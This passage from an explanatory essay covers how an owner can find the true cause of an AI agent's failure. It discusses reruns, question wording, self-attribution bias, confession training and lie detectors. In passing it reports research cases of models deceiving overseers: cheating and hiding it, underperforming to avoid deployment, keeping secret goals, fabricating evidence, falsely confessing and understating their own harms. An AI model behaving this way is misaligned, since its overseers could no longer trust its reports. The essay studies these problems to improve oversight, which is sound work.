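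Testing one factor at a time can also miss a cause when two faults are each enough to produce the failure. Suppose that, besides the lost note, the agent's permission to edit the calendar had expired on Thursday night. The task would still fail if the owner restored only the note or renewed only the permission, so the owner might dismiss both causes. Only runs with both repaired would show that they matter. Testing every combination of three suspected causes takes 160 runs, at 20 runs for each of the eight combinations.

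Conversely, a change can fix a failure without revealing its cause. A reminder on Friday morning would probably have got the schedule posted, but the owner had never sent reminders, so the lack of one doesn't explain why this week was different. Ma and colleagues found that any one of several corrections could fix the same failed task. They reviewed 29 cases from the Who&When benchmark and judged the official answer about the failing step to be uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could contain its own decisive error.

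A failed task cannot be rerun properly if the provider has withdrawn the model that made the mistake, because running the task on a successor shows only what the successor does. The model behind an agent can change. News reports have named three Claude models for Luna since April 2026.

The agent's environment is also hard to restore. Ma and colleagues could not use the published logs of earlier failures, because the messages alone were not enough to rebuild the state. They had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at each step, and adding checkpoints to existing agent software took considerable engineering work. Even with a checkpoint, an agent may do something new in a rerun, such as asking a supplier a question it didn't ask the first time. Somebody then has to make up the supplier's reply, which may affect whether the agent fails.

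### When reruns are worth the cost

The owner should first consider whether the result would change what she does. Clarifying the instruction takes her a minute, and putting standing instructions in a file that the software reloads after every compaction might take an hour. If both are harmless, she can do both without learning which one mattered.

Reruns are easier to justify when the competing explanations require different, expensive repairs, or when the failure returns after an apparent fix. They are also worth considering if somebody's job depends on the explanation. An employer about to discipline an employee because an agent blamed them for a failure should check the records first, and rerun the task if the records don't show whether the agent's claim is true.

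Rare failures take the most runs to test. If an agent fails in 1% of runs and a repair would halve that rate, the owner would need roughly 4,700 runs with the repair and another 4,700 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In such cases, it usually takes less work to add a safeguard that catches the failure whatever its cause, such as an alert when nobody is on the schedule for the next day.

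She can roughly estimate the cost by running the unchanged agent five times. If it fails as often as the shop's agent did, at least one run will almost certainly fail. If none fails, either the failure is rare or the restored state lacks something that contributed to it, and it is too early to compare conditions.

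## Getting a more accurate account from the agent

The owner will often want an answer from the agent before she has time to check records or rerun the task. The usefulness of that answer depends partly on what she asks and what the agent can read when it replies. Developers can also train models to report their own faults, but so far this training has been better at getting models to admit faults than to explain them.

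### Two questions about the same Saturday

The question "Why did you not schedule anyone?" implies that the agent decided to leave the roster blank. In the invented staffing case, the agent replies, "Both employees had time off, so there was nobody to open the shop."

The owner could instead give the agent read-only access to the trace and ask for a timeline: "List the events from Monday to Saturday that affected the weekend schedule. Cite a trace entry for each one and mark anything you have inferred. If the records don't show a cause, write 'cause unknown'." A good answer, also invented, might look like this:

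| Statement | Trace entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| You asked for the weekend schedule by noon on Friday. | Message server, Mon 09:12 | Recorded |
| I wrote a to-do note about it. | Agent's own text, Mon 09:13 | Recorded |
| The summary made on Thursday leaves out the note. | Agent software, Thu 16:40 | Recorded |
| I made no calendar calls on Friday. | Tool log, Fri 09:05–18:00 | Recorded |
| I probably missed the schedule because the note was gone. | None | Inferred |
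| Why the summary left out the note | None | Cause unknown |

The owner can check this answer in a few minutes by opening four entries. The agent could still omit the compaction or cite an entry that doesn't support its statement. Without access to the trace, it might invent the entries, as the GPT-5 vending agent invented input fields for a script that didn't exist. But the owner can catch a false citation much more easily than a false story about staff leave.

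### Which parts of the wording researchers have tested

There is good evidence that models often accept a false assumption in a question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions. They worded each question at five strengths, from a neutral query to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% with the strongest wording.

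Requiring citations did not prevent errors. In a manual review of 240 answers that supported false claims, about 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly all in response to requests to write something supporting the claim. "Show me the entry that proves they were on leave" is therefore a bad request, even though it asks for evidence. The owner should ask for the staffing entries, whatever they show.

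Suggesting a cause to the agent is risky too. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) tested a diagnostic system on ten technical problems, with and without a user's plausible but wrong guess about the cause. The system adopted the wrong guess in two of the ten cases. It was designed to treat guesses as unproven, so an ordinary agent might do worse.

Emphasis or an example can also suggest a cause to the agent. In one case in *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a bug report stressed how a group of servers reached agreement, and the agent followed that emphasis to a "wrong but coherent diagnosis", although the fault was elsewhere. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on computer faults with a worked example in the prompt. When the example had a different cause from the new fault, 44% of the model's answers copied the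 example's cause. An owner who shows the agent a sample report should therefore leave the cause blank.

Some evidence supports asking the agent for several possible causes. Marozzo and Liò's system lists several causes, asks questions that could distinguish them, and changes its first diagnosis only if it can cite an observation in favour of another. On 100 problems from technical forums, it scored 79.2 out of 100, while the same model scored 72.8 when it reasoned and asked questions without this structure. Removing the step that looks for evidence against the leading cause lowered the score to 74.0. However, the confidence intervals for 79.2 and 72.8 overlap, and the same model also graded the answers. If the system had always chosen the best cause on its list, it would have averaged 89.2, so the alternatives are worth reading as well as the agent's final choice.

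None of these experiments asked an agent about its own failure, but they support leaving assumptions and suspected causes out of the question. It is also reasonable to have the agent cite an entry for every claim and mark its inferences, and to let it answer "cause unknown". These practices make an answer easier to check, but the experiments don't show that they make the agent's account more accurate.

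*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a fuller report format for diagnosing faults in vehicle software. Each report contains one causal statement that evidence could refute, the evidence for and against it, predictions, and open questions. A prediction would also be useful in the shop agent's report. If losing the note caused the blank roster, any other instruction that Thursday's summary dropped was probably not carried out either, which the owner can check.

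### Before or after the agent sees the records

If the owner asks before showing the agent any records, she can see how it explains the failure unaided and later compare that explanation with the trace. But the explanation stays in the context window, and the agent may then search the records for evidence to support it. If the agent sees the records first, it may find the lost note, but it may also build a plausible story around the wrong entries. She can avoid choosing by saving the session and asking one copy of the agent with the records and another without them.

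An agent may overlook the important entry even when it has the whole trace. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in software services. A closer analysis of four of the agent systems found that agents more often left decisive evidence unused in failed investigations.

The agent may also judge its own conduct too kindly in the conversation where it acted. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code changes. A model rated its change either in the conversation where it had written it or in a new conversation, where the researchers put the change in the user's message. Models tended to rate the same change as safer and more correct in the original conversation.

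The bias made the ratings less useful for telling working code from faulty code. In the coding test, a working change had a 0.99 probability of getting a higher rating than a faulty one when the model rated changes in a new conversation. The probability fell to 0.92 when the model rated its change in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Telling the model that it had written the change did not by itself produce the bias, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

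A new session is better suited to judging what went wrong. But only the original session still has the internal states from the time of the action, if compaction has not removed them. The owner can ask the original session which messages to look at, then ask a new session whether those messages explain the failure.

### What repeated answers can reveal

Asking the agent the same question in several new sessions is an easy way to expose guesswork. If the agent reads the same records in five sessions and names five different causes, most of the answers must be wrong or incomplete, but agreement between sessions is harder to interpret.

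In the earlier invented figures, leave caused 10% of the shop's staffing failures. The agent blamed leave for 90% of those and for 30% of the others. If five sessions all blamed leave and their errors were independent, the probability that leave was the cause would be:

0.1 × 0.9⁵ / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 96%

But if all five draw on the same stock excuse, as copies of one model may, either all of them will give it or none will. Five matching answers are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability is still 25%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the answers alone.

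The owner can test this by asking the same question about a weekend when she knows the shop closed for a reason other than leave. If the answers from the different sessions again agree on leave, she should give their agreement little weight.

Varying the method helps more than repeating the question. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system in which separate sessions use different techniques, such as building a timeline or repeatedly asking "why?", and agreement on a cause counts as corroboration. That is reasonable, although a false entry in the agent's notes could mislead every session that reads it. Marozzo and Liò's system continues after its two diagnoses agree if a rival cause remains unchallenged. The owner can do something similar by asking what record would contradict the agreed cause, then looking for it.

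### Giving the trace to a different model

A different model is not explaining its own action, and its usual excuses may differ from the agent's. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, provide indirect evidence that it is also at little disadvantage as an outsider. They asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then correlated the predictions with measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no relation.

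The correlation between a model's predictions of its own behaviour and its actual behaviour was 0.04 when it had only a description of the situation, and 0.19 when it also had records of its past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the model's behaviour from the same records. The predictions were about general tendencies, so the results don't show which model would better explain one blank roster. But they suggest that the useful information was in the records and that the model under study had no advantage in reading them.

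An outside model makes errors too. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing with Insights* that relying entirely on a language model to judge agent failures gives unreliable results. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) describes one common error, blaming the component that reported the problem. In its example, a web service logs a fault in another service, and the model blames the web service. A model reading the shop's trace might similarly blame the calendar because that is where the gap appears.

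Another error is to blame whatever looks most abnormal. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* examined an existing diagnostic method and found that 72% of its top answers named the component with the most unusual readings. The method was right in 83% of cases where that component was the cause and in none of the others. A reviewer with this habit would miss Thursday's summary.

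As with the automated tools, the second model should not see the agent's explanation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents a plausible but wrong diagnosis of a bug. Some agents adopted it and made an unnecessary repair, while others checked the code and rejected it. Somebody still has to test any cause that either model proposes. For example, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change its surroundings.

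### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own violations. After answering a user, the model receives a separate message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats and admits it, it keeps any reward for cheating and earns a second one for the admission.

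Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect this to encourage honesty. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task but has a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, and a 50% chance of fooling the judge when it denies having cheated. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more on average than denying. That condition is easy to meet, because a model that cheated can usually point out how it did it.

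OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model broke instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the lengths wrong, and it admitted this in its confession. OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's main answers fooled the judge more often as training went on, but its confessions became more accurate.

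Most of the missed violations came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The shop agent's failure was of this kind, since after Thursday's compaction it could honestly report that it had followed every instruction in its context window.

A confession may also admit the fault without giving the reason. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, a model had a motive to answer badly because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not mention that motive. The researchers also had a monitoring model look for influences such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases, it did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They caution that a model's confession may honestly answer the questions people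 ask and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, obtained honest admissions with much simpler training. They trained GPT-4.1 to say truthfully whether its answer to a question had been correct, using 385 school-level questions that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking flights with only one airline, and told it to keep the goal confidential.

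When asked directly about hidden goals, the untrained model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one in only 0% to 1% of cases. Starting with questions that had fixed answer choices and moving gradually to open questions worked best for drawing out the details, and a supervisor could try the same order.

Confession training could alter how a model does its main job, because it changes the weights the model uses for that job. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an add-on that the software switches off while the model works.

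### Training models to explain what influenced them

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to training a model to report causes. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A", then asked them again without the line to see whether its answers changed.

Before training, Qwen3-8B's descriptions of the effect of removing the hint were correct in 8.9% of cases. A copy trained on the results of such comparisons was correct in 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, reached 58.1%, which suggests that the Qwen copy benefited from some access to its own workings.

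The hint was a single line in a short question, so it is unclear whether such training would help an agent explain a week of work. To train an agent this way, researchers would first need to establish the causes of many failures by rerunning them. Li, Guo and colleagues say people must still check a model's reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Blandfort and Pawar found other limits when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the improvement did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

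If an agent knows the cause of its failure and hides it, a lie detector might help. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested several detectors on models trained to deny a behaviour that they discussed openly in their chain of thought. Detectors that used the models' internal numbers or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the truth.

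### A cause the agent cannot see

The main objection to relying on such training is that it can teach a model to admit faults it can recognise, but can't supply a cause it has no access to. In the notation used earlier, the agent draws its explanation from p(explanation | context now, question). Training changes the probabilities, but it doesn't restore anything to the context. Suppose a lost note and a calendar fault would leave the agent with identical context windows, and therefore identical internal states. Then:

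p(explanation | context after lost note, question) = p(explanation | context after calendar fault, question)

If the two causes are equally common, an agent that always names the same one will be right half the time, however well developers have trained it. The successful experiments avoided this problem because the relevant text was in the model's input. Li, Phuong and Tan put the secret goal in the model's instructions, and Li, Guo and colleagues put the hint in the question.

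Supporters of training can reply that an agent doesn't need to know the cause to learn when to say "cause unknown", because whether to say it depends only on what the agent can see now. For example, if the agent sees a summary in place of the week's messages, it can tell that information is missing.

Li, Phuong and Tan's results give this reply some support. They trained the model on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and it learned to admit a hidden goal when it had one without inventing one when it didn't. But it had the information it needed in both cases, so it learned to distinguish "yes" from "no", which is easier than recognising "unknown". Other training may make models worse at recognising "unknown". Sathyanathan and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models were less likely than other models to decline unanswerable questions.

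Agents could plausibly be trained to say that the cause of their own failure is unknown, but none of these experiments tried it. Developers could test this with failures whose causes they know. They would remove the messages that reveal the cause from half of the records and reward the answer "cause unknown" only for that half. An agent that always gave that answer would be wrong half the time, so it would have to learn to tell whether a record shows the cause.

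Even an agent that said "unknown" too often might do less damage than one that guessed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) says that silence is merely unhelpful to people auditing a model, while a confident false report can lead them to pursue the wrong hypothesis.

### When the agent confesses to anything

An agent can also accept blame for things it did not do. Suppose the owner asks, "You told them both to stay at home, didn't you?" and the agent apologises and promises to consult her next time, although the trace contains no such message. The owner may stop investigating because the agent sounds candid and agrees with her.

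*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a false confession from a model that researchers had trained as a harmless control. The model had no implanted fault, but it confessed to specific goals related to maximising user engagement and collecting data, and these details were largely determined by the question it was asked.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests why this might happen. A model trained to follow users' preferences may accept a claim simply because it can't refute it. After compaction, an agent can refute very few claims about its own past.

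When nobody accuses them of anything in particular, models tend instead to understate their faults. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of capable AI agents in general. An agent's general assurances may therefore be too favourable, even if it readily accepts a specific accusation.

An apology doesn't reliably show that the agent has changed its position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild disagreement and 42.4% of replies to strong disagreement, but how often they revised their claims did not increase to match. Grok 4.1 kept its original claim in more than 85% of the replies in which it apologised, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 usually conceded when it apologised.

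Early results suggest that confession training does not lead models to make many more false admissions. Barak and colleagues report that training had little effect on confessions when the model had done nothing wrong, and Li, Phuong and Tan's trained model seldom made false admissions. However, both tests used standard questions, which put less pressure on the agent than an owner who insists on a particular fault.

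The owner can test for over-confession directly. Cooney and colleagues asked their models control questions about behaviour that the models did not have. She could similarly accuse a copy of the agent of something she knows it didn't do, such as cancelling a delivery that never existed. Using a copy keeps the false accusation out of the working agent's notes. If the agent admits to 90% of its real faults and 80% of invented ones, an admission raises a 50% suspicion to only:

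0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Even a true confession may not help much. "I forgot, and I'll be more careful" correctly blames the shop agent, but it doesn't identify Thursday's compaction. The owner should ask which trace entry supports the confession, just as she would for an excuse. If the agent can't cite one, she should record the cause as unknown and keep looking.
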